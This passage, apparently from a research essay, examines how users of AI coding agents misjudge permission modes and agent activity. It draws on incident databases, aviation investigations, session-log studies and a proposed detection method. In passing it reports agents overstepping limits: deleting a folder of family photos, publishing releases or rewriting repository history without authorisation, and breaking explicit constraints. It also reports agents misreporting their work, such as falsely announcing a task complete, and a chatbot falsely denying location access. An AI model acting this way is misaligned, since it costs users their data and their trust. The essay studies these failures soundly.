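The last row is closest to mistaken activity and has the fewest incidents, but mistaken activity may not be rare. Someone who wrongly thinks an agent has finished may lose only an afternoon, and few people would report that to a public database. The row also includes cases in which users knew they couldn't see what was happening. In one, a user who had asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

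The table has no separate row for mistaken scope. The researchers originally had a separate group for cases in which users couldn't tell what an agent could access or do for them, but later merged it into the first row because in both kinds of case the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. That row now includes a Snapchat chatbot that told a user it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's, and an OpenAI agent that was asked to find cheap eggs and bought a dozen. The first user received false information about what the product could access. The second may have known that the agent could make purchases but not expected it to.

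The researchers based every category on observable evidence in the reports and avoided inferring mental states. This helped them agree on the coding, but it means no total in the table can serve as a count of mode confusion.

High-autonomy incidents make up 54 of the 60 cases in which users saw the failure too late, their largest share of any failure type. This fits the difference between chatbots, which give answers, and agents, which take actions, but the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from the sizes of the counts. About two-thirds of all incidents were at low autonomy, and many of those involved chatbots with no permission modes.

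### Why reports cannot give rates

To calculate how often users are confused, researchers need to know how many sessions took place and how many confusions nobody reported. Incident databases contain neither. Suppose that $N$ is the number of sessions, $c$ the share in which the user is confused about the mode, $h$ the share of those confusions that cause trouble someone notices, and $r$ the share of those that someone reports. The number of reports is then

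$$R=N\cdot c\cdot h\cdot r.$$

Report counts alone don't show how common mode confusion is. For example, 100 reports from a million sessions could mean that users were confused in 10% of sessions, if one confusion in ten causes noticeable trouble and users report one in a hundred of those. If half of all confusions cause noticeable trouble and users report a fifth of those, the figure is 0.1%.

A database can also miss published incidents. The taxonomy's researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the sample was typical, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all qualifying incidents. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omissions affect the counts more than the types.

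The Strasbourg investigators found similar gaps in aviation, even though reporting there is much better. At least two earlier incidents closely resembled the suspected confusion between angle and speed, but neither the manufacturer nor the certifying authorities knew of them. Some crews hadn't thought such events worth reporting. French rules also didn't guarantee that pilots who reported their own mistakes would escape discipline. One airline had already forbidden its pilots to use the angle mode because it didn't want to pay for the extra training.

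The investigators judged only one of their sources reliable enough for detailed analysis of such incidents. That source was an airline that automatically searched its flight recordings for irregularities, examined the significant ones, and interviewed the crew if necessary. The airline kept the results within the company because it feared upsetting the staff agreement that made the system possible.

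In 2013, a working group advising the FAA on flight deck automation similarly found that accident investigations were not designed to diagnose how underlying factors interact, partly because nobody collects the necessary data. It also described the relationship between incidents and accidents as complex, so a rise in one need not predict a rise in the other. The group recommended combining data from several dissimilar sources. It still considered the evidence strong enough to recommend better training in mode awareness and, in the longer term, fewer and simpler modes with clearer feedback when they change.

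### What hindsight adds

Investigators know the outcome before they start. Investigators of the Strasbourg crash knew that the difference between "-3.3" and "-33" might have killed 87 people, but to the crew the reading was one small number among many. The official report acknowledges that its analysis rests on an understanding of events that may differ substantially from the one people had at the time.

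Knowing the outcome can also make earlier events look like warnings. Seven weeks before the crash, the same captain had reported that his A320 was descending at 5,000 feet per minute in another autopilot mode, and he had overridden the autopilot to slow the descent. The airline and the manufacturer found no explanation. They had two hypotheses, a change in the wind and his use of the airbrakes, and neither involved him confusing the modes.

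Mode confusion can seem a more certain cause each time an accident is retold. In the official report, the investigators called a set of mistakes "quite probable", including the captain possibly dialling the wrong number. In its later summary, the FAA wrote that they had found it "highly probable" that the crew selected a vertical speed when they wanted an angle. The investigators also chose which hypotheses to keep partly by which most deserved preventive measures. This is a sensible way to improve safety, but it means that a hypothesis they kept may not be the most likely cause.

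Even a proven confusion may explain less of an accident than it seems to. What matters is how much more common it is in accidents than on ordinary flights:

$$\frac{P(\text{confusion}\mid\text{accident})}{P(\text{confusion}\mid\text{ordinary flight})}.$$

Investigators study accidents closely but rarely examine uneventful flights in the same detail. The Brazilian pilots surveyed by Albano and colleagues, for example, mostly described confusions that had no effect on the flight. The NTSB found that the Asiana crash was probably caused not only by the unintended loss of automatic speed control, but also because the crew managed their descent badly, monitored their speed poorly and abandoned the landing too late.

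Complaints about agents may have the opposite bias. Someone who misread the mode has little reason to file a bug report, and may blame the agent without realising that the mistake was their own. Agents' confessions don't correct for this. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. A language model can produce such a confession in response to an angry user whatever caused the deletion, and the confession is no evidence of what the person who issued the token believed.

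## What studies of agent session logs have found

A session log records a user's messages, the agent's replies and the agent's tool calls. Unlike an incident report, it exists even when nothing went wrong. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of logs that programmers made public, counting how often users stop or correct an agent and sorting the reasons. These counts don't include how often users were wrong about the permission mode.

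### How often users stop or correct an agent

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves each session alongside the code it produced, and had chosen to publish their logs. The second version, from September 2026, contains over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

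In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user prompt and the work that follows it. They pushed back in another 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

The pushback category is broad, so finding it in half of all turns doesn't imply constant conflict. "Actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction even if the agent did exactly what the user had asked. The labels are also rough. Two people independently labelled 90 prompts as pushback or not and agreed on 94% of them, but the small language model that labelled the full collection matched only 79 of 100 agreed human labels. The true rate of pushback would be about 25% if all the model's errors were false alarms and about 67% if they were all misses.

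Users also stop agents for many reasons unrelated to modes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the common reasons for 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, as classified by Claude. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The list doesn't include mistakes about the mode. However, a user who stops an agent because it seems to hang may be wrong about whether it is still working, and Claude couldn't ask users about this when it classified the interruptions.

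One pattern in SWE-chat does involve a change of mode. The tool call that ends planning in Claude Code makes up about 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often step in just before the agent starts changing code. Some of these interruptions may be refused plans, if the log counts refusals that way. Either way, a user who stops the agent at this point probably understands that editing is about to begin, so the pattern is better evidence of awareness of the mode than of confusion about it.

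Some of the worst sessions may be missing. Entire.io publishes a log together with the code that the developer keeps, so a session can go unrecorded if the developer discards all the code. For example, a collection like this might not include the session of the Cursor user who came back to about 50 unwanted files.

### 16,118 breakdowns

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what users object to. They combined 5,785 sessions from the first version of SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had saved using another tool, SpecStory. The 20,574 sessions involved Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and other agents.

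They searched these sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent, counting only those that the developer had visibly corrected or objected to. In the first stage, the language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in turn 8 may only make sense given an instruction in turn 3. It recorded each breakdown with quotations from the conversation.

The researchers inspected 100 of these records and found two recurring errors. The model sometimes criticised an agent for behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer. It also blamed agents for not doing work that they may have done outside the visible log. In a second stage, the model therefore checked every record against its quotations and discarded those without enough support, keeping 16,118 of 29,896 (54%).

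Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine breakdowns. They also rated how completely the method had found the breakdowns in 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

| What the agent did | Share of breakdowns |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
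| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

A breakdown can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%. They are shares of breakdowns, not sessions, so agents did not necessarily break a constraint in 38% of sessions.

The precision of 0.93 shows that nearly all of these breakdowns happened, but their causes were much harder to label. Two people who labelled the same 100 records agreed on the cause in 65% of them, and the model matched their final labels in 72%.

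### When the user's mistake counts as the agent's

Tang and colleagues sorted the causes of breakdowns into seven codes, none of which covers a user's mistaken belief. The closest code, for ambiguous or incomplete instructions, accounts for 15% of breakdowns. The most common, at 36%, covers cases where the agent failed to follow a clear instruction and no more specific cause applied. In another 27%, the cause could not be determined from the log.

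One of their examples of a broken constraint shows how a mode error could be counted in these figures. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to. If the agent itself was choosing to ask, it was ignoring an instruction, but if the software was showing approval prompts, the developer may have believed that a chat message could turn them off, which it can't in Claude Code. The published description doesn't specify which kind of confirmation was involved.

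The table applies the study's rules to five invented cases in which the user is wrong about the mode or the agent's activity.

| What happens | Likely record |
|---|---|
| The user thinks plan mode blocks every edit, the agent edits a file, and the user objects | The agent broke a constraint or went beyond the request |
| The user types "stop asking me", the software keeps showing approval prompts, and the user complains | The agent broke a constraint |
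| The user thinks the agent is working, finds it waiting at a prompt, and approves without comment | None |
| The user notices that the session is in the wrong mode and switches | None |
| The user never notices | None |

The method misses the last three cases because the user doesn't push back. It even misses users who discover the mistake and fix it, because they have no complaint about the agent.

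A real example is just as hard to interpret. A developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Tang and colleagues reasonably count this as an agent going beyond the request. The developer may also have believed that a question could not lead to an edit, like the Cursor user who typed "let's use it" in plan mode. Or the developer may have known that it could, and expected better judgment from the agent.

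Cases in which agents misreported their work are close to mistaken activity. One agent announced that all ten parts of a task were complete, and the developer immediately ran into a database error. Anyone who trusted the announcement would have been wrong about whether the work was finished. But this developer had just asked the agent to check everything again, which suggests the developer had some doubt.

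Only 11 of the 16,118 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent did something it wasn't authorised to do, such as publishing a release without confirmation or rewriting a repository's history. The study doesn't code for whether the developer thought the software would stop the agent, which would be especially useful to know in these cases.

Tang and colleagues told the model not to infer what developers were privately thinking. This was sensible for a study of agent failures, because without that rule the model would probably have invented many beliefs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* has a category for users who can't tell what the agent is doing, but neither Tang and colleagues nor Baumann and colleagues have one like it.

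The number of breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving broken constraints grew. The data ends about four months before Anthropic began making auto mode the default, so it can't show how that change affected users.

### Coding what users wrongly believe

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for users' false beliefs in chatbot logs rather than agent logs. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024.

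This chatbot suited the purpose because its configuration was public. It could not open web pages, run code, receive files or remember earlier conversations, and it produced only text. The researchers therefore knew what the chatbot could do and had to infer only what the user believed.

One study defines a misconception as a user's mistaken belief that a tool can do something it can't, or a failure to notice one of its critical properties. Language models screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code and flagged those that might include a misconception. One researcher then read every flagged conversation, and three colleagues each checked 100 of them. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of these contained at least one of eight potential misconceptions.

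| Code | What the user seems to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The chatbot can read a web page | 221 |
| Algebra | It calculates like a calculator | 85 |
| Code execution | It can run a program | 84 |
| Non-text output | It can produce an image, a sound or a video | 62 |
| Session memory | It remembers an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Local machine access | It can act on the user's computer | 7 |
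| Continuous training | It knows about the latest software versions | 6 |
| Clear session | A typed command resets the conversation | 5 |

Coders agreed moderately at first, reaching a kappa of 0.52 with an earlier set of 11 codes (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team then kept only the codes with clear examples, and three people applied these to 30 other conversations, reaching 0.62. Agreement rose to 0.72 after they discussed their differences, corrected some oversights and narrowed the algebra code. Because the increase is partly a result of the discussion, 0.62 is a better guide to how well people agree when they work alone.

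Even a clear code doesn't establish what the user believed. Someone who asks a chatbot to open a link may think it can, or may be testing whether it can. About 18% of the 450 conversations looked as if they might contain pasted homework, so a request for a screenshot could have come from a teacher's assignment. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call what they found potential misconceptions. They coded the assumptions behind each prompt and dropped themes that were too ambiguous. For example, they couldn't agree on whether someone who asks if a program "works" expects the chatbot to run it.

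The evidence is stronger when a user insists. One user asked for a picture of a mathematical function, received code for drawing it, and replied, "no, I mean, directly draw a plot in this chat window." The user could have accepted the code but explicitly asked for something the chatbot couldn't do.

The rarest code, applied to five users, is the closest to a mode error. Most of them typed only "clear", which empties the screen in many command-line programs but was an ordinary message here. One chatbot answered "Understood!" and offered more help. No chatbot told its user that the command didn't exist. All five users carried on, usually with a new task, so it is unclear whether they noticed that nothing had been reset.

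In the same study, 18% of users (identified by internet address) who expected the chatbot to read web pages showed this expectation in more than one conversation. Nobody asked for an image or other non-text output in more than one conversation. The chatbot explicitly refused in 63% of the conversations about non-text output but in only 25% of those about web pages, where it could easily make up an answer. People may keep a false belief longer when nothing visibly fails. But users who were refused may also have stopped using the chatbot, and the logs can't separate the two explanations.

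All eight codes describe people who expected too much. Someone who underestimates what a tool can do has no reason to make a request that reveals the mistake. For example, an agent user who wrongly believes that a session is in Manual mode may type the same prompts as one who knows it is in auto.

### Which modes people choose

Anthropic can see which mode its users' sessions are in. In February 2026 it reported that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%.

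Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and people who see fewer prompts do have more reason to interrupt. But the figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Manual mode was also still the default, so some of the increase may come from people discovering the other settings.

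In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. It cites the 3% figure as evidence that people approve prompts by reflex. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so attention alone doesn't explain the gap. The figures also don't show whether people who approved a plan realised that doing so could change the permission mode.

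Users' permission rules may be a bigger source of mistaken beliefs about what an agent is allowed to do. As of June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent use a programming language such as Python without asking. Anthropic considers these rules practically the same as allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything. Someone who wrote such a rule to avoid prompts for a few harmless scripts may not know this. Others surely do, and settings files don't distinguish the two groups.

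Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode and may use each for different work, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. The grades also don't measure what users thought the agent was allowed to do.

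A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's August figures. Some users choose it each time, while others may have set it up months ago and forgotten. As of September, plan mode did not block edits in these sessions, so a user who relied on it to prevent changes would have been wrong. The figures don't show how many of these users switched to plan mode or what they thought it would do.

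## How to detect a mistaken belief in a session log

A session log can record which permission mode was active when a user typed a message, but not which mode the user thought was active. A researcher has to infer the user's belief from what they typed, approved, interrupted or ignored. SWE-chat and the study by Tang and colleagues counted users' objections to agents, but no published study appears to have coded agent logs for mistaken beliefs about permissions. Published work supports several parts of the study design proposed below, but nobody seems to have tried them together.

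For the study, a user is confused at a given moment if they would give a wrong answer to "What may the agent do now without asking you?" or, for mistaken activity, to "Is the agent working, waiting or finished?" "I'm not sure" doesn't count as a wrong answer. A session counts as confused if the user is confused at any point during it.

### Recovering what the agent was allowed to do

Claude Code saves each session as a file with one entry per line. *claude-code-transcripts*, a third-party program for reading these files on the code site docs.rs, lists their fields as of April 2026. Each message has a timestamp, and a user's message has optional fields for the permission mode and the version of Claude Code. Other entries have no timestamp, only a mode and a session identifier, so a researcher must date them by their position in the file.

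A log that records the mode only when the user sends a message leaves gaps. Suppose a user types a request in plan mode at 10:00, approves the plan, and types nothing more until 10:40, when the log shows the mode as auto. The agent may have changed dozens of files in between. A timestamped entry for leaving plan mode narrows down when the change happened, but it doesn't record which mode came next.

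Telemetry, the usage data a company can collect from its developers' sessions, fills some of the gaps. The table lists the main sources.

| Source | What it adds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's saved sessions | The conversation, and the mode with many user messages | The exact time of some mode changes |
| Claude Code's telemetry events | Each mode change, with the old mode, the new mode and the trigger | The user's words, unless someone turns them on |
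| Claude Code's traces | How long each tool call waited for a permission decision | Everything, unless someone turns tracing on |
| Claude Code's hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) | The mode at many events | The mode when a session starts or ends, when a subagent starts, and around context compaction |
| Codex's telemetry | The approval policy when a session starts, and each decision on a tool call | Apparently, later changes of policy |

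Elastic's *claude code*, documentation for importing this telemetry into Elastic's search software, describes the event for mode changes. Anthropic's *monitoring usage* documentation describes the traces as of 25 November 2026. *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec*, one developer's notes, describes the gaps in the hooks, and the Codex details come from a blog post, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), so both accounts need checking against current versions.

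The saved sessions contain the user's words but don record mode changes precisely. The telemetry does, but it omits the user's words by default, so a study needs both. Based on the docs.rs parser, a saved message can include an identifier that matches it to the same prompt in the telemetry.

Even a complete record of the mode is not enough to determine what the agent was allowed to do. In Anthropic's toolkit for building applications on Claude Code, as of 24 November 2026, an allow rule can approve a tool call before any prompt appears. A developer can also set a stricter mode for one connected service than for the rest of the session. Settings files are not enough either, because a project's file can specify auto or bypass mode without that setting taking effect in a live session.

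Researchers should look at individual decisions as well as modes. Anthropic's telemetry distinguishes tool calls that the configuration or a hook decided from those that the user accepted, rejected or aborted. If the configuration accepted an edit, the software let it through without waiting for the user, regardless of the mode's label. According to Anthropic, Cowork's decision records can also include the permission mode and the classifier's verdict, starting with version 3.1623.0 of the desktop app.

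None of these sources includes a picture of the user's screen, which matters because a display can be wrong, as when a phone shows Manual for a terminal session in bypass mode. A user misled by that display is mistaken for a different reason than a user who overlooked a correct label.

Tool results in the saved files have the same entry type as messages the user typed, so a count of user messages could include them by mistake. Some entries also contain text that the interface hides from the user, and someone coding the log could read a hidden plan-mode reminder and wrongly conclude that the user had seen it. The parser skips any entry type it doesn't recognise, so it could omit a new kind of mode record from the data without reporting an error.

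### Signs of a false belief

Once the researcher knows which mode the agent was in, they can look for behaviour that would make more sense in another mode. Every sign in the table can also occur without a mistaken belief.

| Sign in the log | What the user may wrongly believe | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "I thought you were only planning" | The session was in plan mode, or plan mode blocked every edit | The user had asked for a plan in another mode, or is scolding an agent that broke a known rule |
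| An interruption seconds after an edit that ran without a prompt | Edits need approval | The edit was wrong, or the user had just remembered something |
| "Don't edit yet", typed when the software already blocks edits | The agent is free to edit | Habit, or doubt that the block will hold |
| A long silence while an approval prompt waits | The agent is working or has finished | The user is at lunch, reading the proposed change, or busy in another session |
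| Several mode changes with no work between them | The user has lost track of the mode or doesn't know what each one does | The user is pressing Shift+Tab to reach a mode further along, or trying the modes out |

"I thought you were only planning" is the best of these signs because the user is reporting a belief. The recorded mode helps show which belief was false. If the session had already left plan mode when the agent edited the file, the user was probably wrong about the mode. If plan mode was still on, the user was wrong about what it allowed. If the session had been in auto mode throughout and the user had typed "just plan for now", the agent may have ignored an instruction. The user had stopped holding the belief before writing about it, so the researcher should date the confusion to the time of the edit.

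An interruption after an unprompted edit is much weaker evidence, since people stop agents for many reasons. Users who switched to auto mode by hand a few minutes earlier are a useful comparison group. They almost certainly know that edits can run without a prompt, so their interruptions must usually have other causes. If users whose sessions started in auto mode by default interrupt no more often after similar edits, an interruption is little evidence of a mistaken belief.

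The order of messages in a session log can be misleading. If a user types a message while the agent is busy, Claude Code puts it in a queue. If the user then interrupts the agent, Anthropic's toolkit normally processes the queued message afterwards. A remark that appears to explain the interruption may therefore have been written before the edit. The saved session can contain timestamped queue entries that would show this.

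The instruction "Don't edit yet" is unnecessary only if the software blocks edits. Plan mode doesn't block them in a terminal session with bypass available, so the user may understand the situation better than the researcher who flagged the instruction. In Manual mode, the instruction may be a sensible way to avoid a series of permission prompts.

Silence takes even more context to interpret. Apart from the two-minute countdowns for critical deletions, Anthropic's permission prompts don't time out, so one that appears at six in the evening can stay open until the next morning. The user's behaviour on returning is more informative than the length of the wait. A user who types "are you done?" while the prompt is still open probably hadn't realised that the agent was waiting for them. A reply sent from Claude Code's agent view while a permission prompt is open may suggest a similar misunderstanding.

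Mode switches in a raw log suggest more confusion than there was. For example, going from Manual to plan takes two presses of Shift+Tab and passes through accept-edits. The researcher should ignore modes that lasted only a second or two, and use the recorded trigger, where there is one, to distinguish key presses from changes that followed a plan's approval. The remaining switches could still come from someone checking the mode, as vi experts did when they pressed Escape an extra time to be sure.

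Two people should code each possible case independently and be allowed to answer "can't tell". They should see only what the user could have seen up to that point in the session, because coders who know that the agent later deleted a folder will read ordinary remarks as warnings. The coders are likely to disagree, as O'Brien and colleagues' coders did when judging a chatbot with no permission modes.

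### Why behaviour alone is weak evidence

A user's behavior doesn't reliably show what they believe about an agent, a problem Plum and Shi illustrate with a texting driver. Someone who walks away during a risky task in auto mode may think the agent will stop and ask, or may know it won't but have to leave anyway. Someone who stays to watch may still wrongly expect a prompt.

Plum and Shi treat mode confusion as a matter of degree, because people can be partly right about how a system's modes work and about which one is active. A user may know that auto mode skips most prompts and still be wrong about whether it prompts before deletions. Coding beliefs about particular actions is therefore better than labeling a person as confused.

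As of 2025, Plum and Shi knew of no standard way to measure mode awareness in driving. They recommend combining measures, because one measure can rule out explanations that another leaves open. In April 2026 they presented a systematic review of definitions and measures as work in progress.

Their advice applies to logs, but two signs from the same log can share an innocent explanation. An impatient user may interrupt and complain often without being wrong about anything. Asking the user has different weaknesses from either sign, so it adds more evidence than a third behavioural sign would.

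### Inferring a belief from a sequence

A single remark may be ambiguous, but a statistical model can combine evidence from the many events in a session. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, by Janssen and colleagues, is a starting point. Their model includes the probability of changing from each driving mode to each other mode. It also includes the probability $b_{ik}$ that the driver believes the car is in mode $k$ when it is in mode $i$. For each $i$, these probabilities add up to 1.

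Janssen and colleagues treat modes as hidden states and beliefs as observations. A log study needs to swap these roles, because there the belief is hidden.

The model also needs to account for what the user believed earlier. In the original model, the chance of a false belief depends only on the current mode, so Janssen and colleagues split one mode into several according to how the driver got there. Their example is a Tesla with its speed control on and its automatic steering off. The driver may have wanted that, may have pulled a lever twice to start automatic steering but had only one pull register, or may have turned the wheel to try to return to full manual control. The model treats these as three modes, each with its own likely beliefs. In a log, it is simpler to carry the user's belief over from one event to the next until something changes it.

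One model of mode confusion in drivers uses the terms "miss" and "false alarm". A miss is when a driver fails to act because they think automation is on when it is off, and a false alarm is when a driver thinks they need to act but doesn't need to. Expecting approval prompts in auto mode would be a false alarm, but with an agent it is usually the more dangerous of the two mistakes.

Some driving research tries to infer hidden states from drivers' eye movements. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* (Schnebelen, Charron and Mars, 2021) compared where 12 people looked in a simulator during 17 minutes of manual driving and 17 minutes of automated driving. They looked at the centre of the road 67% of the time when driving manually and 41% when the car drove itself. A model that used only this share misclassified three of the 24 drives. Models that also used glances at other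 areas, or shifts of gaze between areas, made no mistakes.

The study estimated the car's actual mode, which the drivers had every reason to know, so its method can't yet identify which mode a driver believes the car is in. If a driver in manual mode looked around like a passenger, the model's output of "automated" might equally reflect a false belief, boredom or distraction. To tell these apart, researchers would need gaze recordings from drivers whose false beliefs they had confirmed in some other way.

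In the dissertation *Fight deck human-automation mode confusion detection*, Lyu used a variant of the hidden Markov model to look for mismatches between a pilot's expectations and the automation's behaviour. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, estimated trust, perceived risk and workload in 20 people in a driving simulator. Their method gives a range of possible values instead of a probability for each, so it needs less data and no assumption about how errors are distributed. This approach could suit a log study that has too few confirmed cases to estimate probabilities, although none of the three states is a belief about the mode.

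### One session, step by step

For an agent session, let $m_t$ be the true mode at step $t$, $b_t$ the mode the user believes is active, and $y_t$ the behaviour in the log. The model needs two sets of probabilities. $P(b_t\mid b_{t-1},m_t)$ describes how beliefs persist or change, for example because the user reads the status bar. $P(y_t\mid b_t,m_t)$ describes how people with a given belief behave in a given mode. After each event, the estimate of the belief becomes

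$$P(b_t\mid y_{1:t},m_{1:t})\ \propto\ P(y_t\mid b_t,m_t)\sum_{b_{t-1}}P(b_t\mid b_{t-1},m_t)\,P(b_{t-1}\mid y_{1:t-1},m_{1:t-1}).$$

The researcher takes the previous estimate, allows for the chance that the user has changed their mind, and then gives more weight to whichever belief makes the new behaviour more likely.

In this example, a user who has worked in Manual mode for months opens a session that starts in auto. Using invented probabilities, there is a 20% chance that the user believes the session is in Manual, and a mistaken user has a 10% chance of noticing the true mode between one step and the next. The user's belief at each step is the one they held just before the behaviour in question.

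| What happens (true mode: auto) | Chance of this if the user believes Manual | Chance if the user believes auto | Estimated chance that the user believes Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a failing test to be fixed | Same | Same | 20% |
| The user types "I'll look at each edit when you ask me" | 6% | 1% | 57% |
| The agent edits a file without a prompt, and the user doesn't react | 60% | 95% | 40% |
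| The agent edits another file, and the user interrupts with "why didn't you ask me?" | 20% | 1% | 92% |

For the second step, the 10% chance of noticing first lowers the estimate from 20% to 18%. The odds are then 18 to 82, and the remark is six times as likely from a mistaken user, which gives

$$\frac{0.18\times 0.06}{0.18\times 0.06+0.82\times 0.01}=0.57.$$

The user's silence in the third step lowers the estimate slightly. A user who expected a prompt would be more likely to object to the edit, but the user may not have been looking.

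A researcher who reads the log afterwards can also use later events to revise earlier estimates. The final complaint raises the estimated chance that the user was mistaken from 40% to 92% at the third step, and from 20% to 93% at the start of the session. A program that warned users during the session couldn't use later events, so at the third step it would have rated the user as more likely right than wrong.

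The result depends entirely on the probabilities in the middle columns. If the user had earlier typed "ask me before every edit", someone who knew the session was in auto would be nearly as likely to complain as someone who didn't, and the last step would prove little. Janssen and colleagues had no measured values for their own probabilities either. The number of values also grows quickly with the number of modes. By their formula, a system with $N$ modes has up to $2(N+1)^2$ links between modes and from modes to beliefs, including one category for anything unforeseen. For the six modes in Claude Code's status bar, that is 98. A first study should cover only one or two confusions, such as believing the session is in Manual when it is in auto.

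### When most flagged sessions are false alarms

Suppose a program uses these signs to flag sessions. It flags 70% of the sessions in which the user is confused (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 95% of those in which the user isn't (its specificity). If users are confused in 2% of sessions, 10,000 sessions divide up as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User confused | 140 | 60 | 200 |
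| User not confused | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Only 140 of the 630 flagged sessions, or 22%, involve a confused user. The share is low because unconfused sessions outnumber confused ones 49 to 1, not because the program is especially bad. Mistakenly flagging even 5% of the unconfused sessions produces more flags than there are confused sessions.

Anyone who reported the flagged share as the rate of confusion would say 6.3%, more than three times the truth. Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests and correct for it. If $f$ is the share of sessions flagged, the true share $p$ satisfies

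$$f=p\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity}),$$

which rearranges to

$$p=\frac{f+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.063+0.95-1}{0.70+0.95-1}=0.02.$$

The correction gives the right answer here because the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. In a real study they would be estimates, and when confusion is rare, a small error in the specificity greatly distorts the corrected result.

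| Specificity the researcher assumes | Corrected estimate of confused sessions |
|---|---|
| 96% | 3.5% |
| 95% (the true value) | 2.0% |
| 94% | 0.5% |
| 93% | Below zero |

To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, a researcher would need about 1,800 sessions in which the user was known to be right. Even then, the estimated rate of confusion could range from about 0.5% to 3.5%.

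Requiring two signs instead of one makes each flag more likely to be correct. If a second sign had the same accuracy and were independent of the first, 80% of the sessions with both signs would be confused. But the program would find only 98 of the 200 confused sessions. Signs from the same log are also seldom independent. Requiring two signs makes sense for finding clear examples to study, but a single sign with a correction is better for estimating how common confusion is.

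### Checking the signs by asking users

Researchers can measure the sensitivity and specificity only in sessions where they know what the user believed. They could find this out by occasionally asking the user. "What may the agent do now without asking?" works well in an interview, but the answers are hard to score. A small window could instead show a question about one action: "If the agent tried to edit this file now, would it go ahead, ask you first, or be blocked?" The window should also include a "not sure" option and a question about how confident the user is, because a user who guesses among three options will be right a third of the time.

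The question about the action needs a definite right answer. In Claude Code, an ordinary edit in the working directory would usually work, but a command that auto mode sends to the classifier would not, since the classifier's verdict isn't known in advance. The status bar should disappear while the question is open. Otherwise users can read the mode off the screen, and the study would measure whether they can find it rather than whether they knew it.

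Researchers should put the question to a random sample of users, including many whose sessions the program didn't flag. A simple random sample would include few confused users, though. If 2% of users are confused, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and the program would have flagged about 14. With so few cases, the program's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

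Asking in every flagged session and in a random sample of the rest is more efficient. In the example, asking in all 630 flagged sessions would find the 140 confused users. Asking in 1,000 of the 9,370 unflagged sessions would find about six more, which scales up to roughly 60. If the sample happened to include only three, that estimate would fall to 28, so the sample of unflagged sessions still needs to be as large as the study can manage.

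Asking also changes what people know. Van der Ploeg and colleagues warn that freezing a task to question someone can interrupt its flow and affect behaviour. A user who has just been asked about permissions will probably look at the status bar when it reappears, and may keep checking it for days. The study should therefore compare the answer only with behaviour from before the question, exclude the rest of the session, and question each person rarely. Comparing these users with a control group that never sees a question, for example on how often they later change modes, would show how large the effect is.

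If a user answers that the agent will ask before editing, but it is about to edit without asking, the researchers should tell them immediately. Leaving the belief uncorrected would give cleaner data, but the user could lose files. After the correction, the session is no longer useful for the study, which is another reason to ask late or at a random time rather than always at the start.

People who dismiss the question may be busier or less careful than those who answer. The question also measures belief at a single moment, so a user who was confused an hour ago and has since noticed will answer correctly. The answers therefore give a lower limit on the share of sessions with any confusion.

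Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a similar approach for drivers that tests knowledge with a questionnaire and records behaviour separately. They consider such hybrid methods more complete than any single measure but slow and hard to scale. The approach is easier to apply to agent products because the software already records much of the behaviour, and only the questions take up people's time.

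### Before and after a change of default

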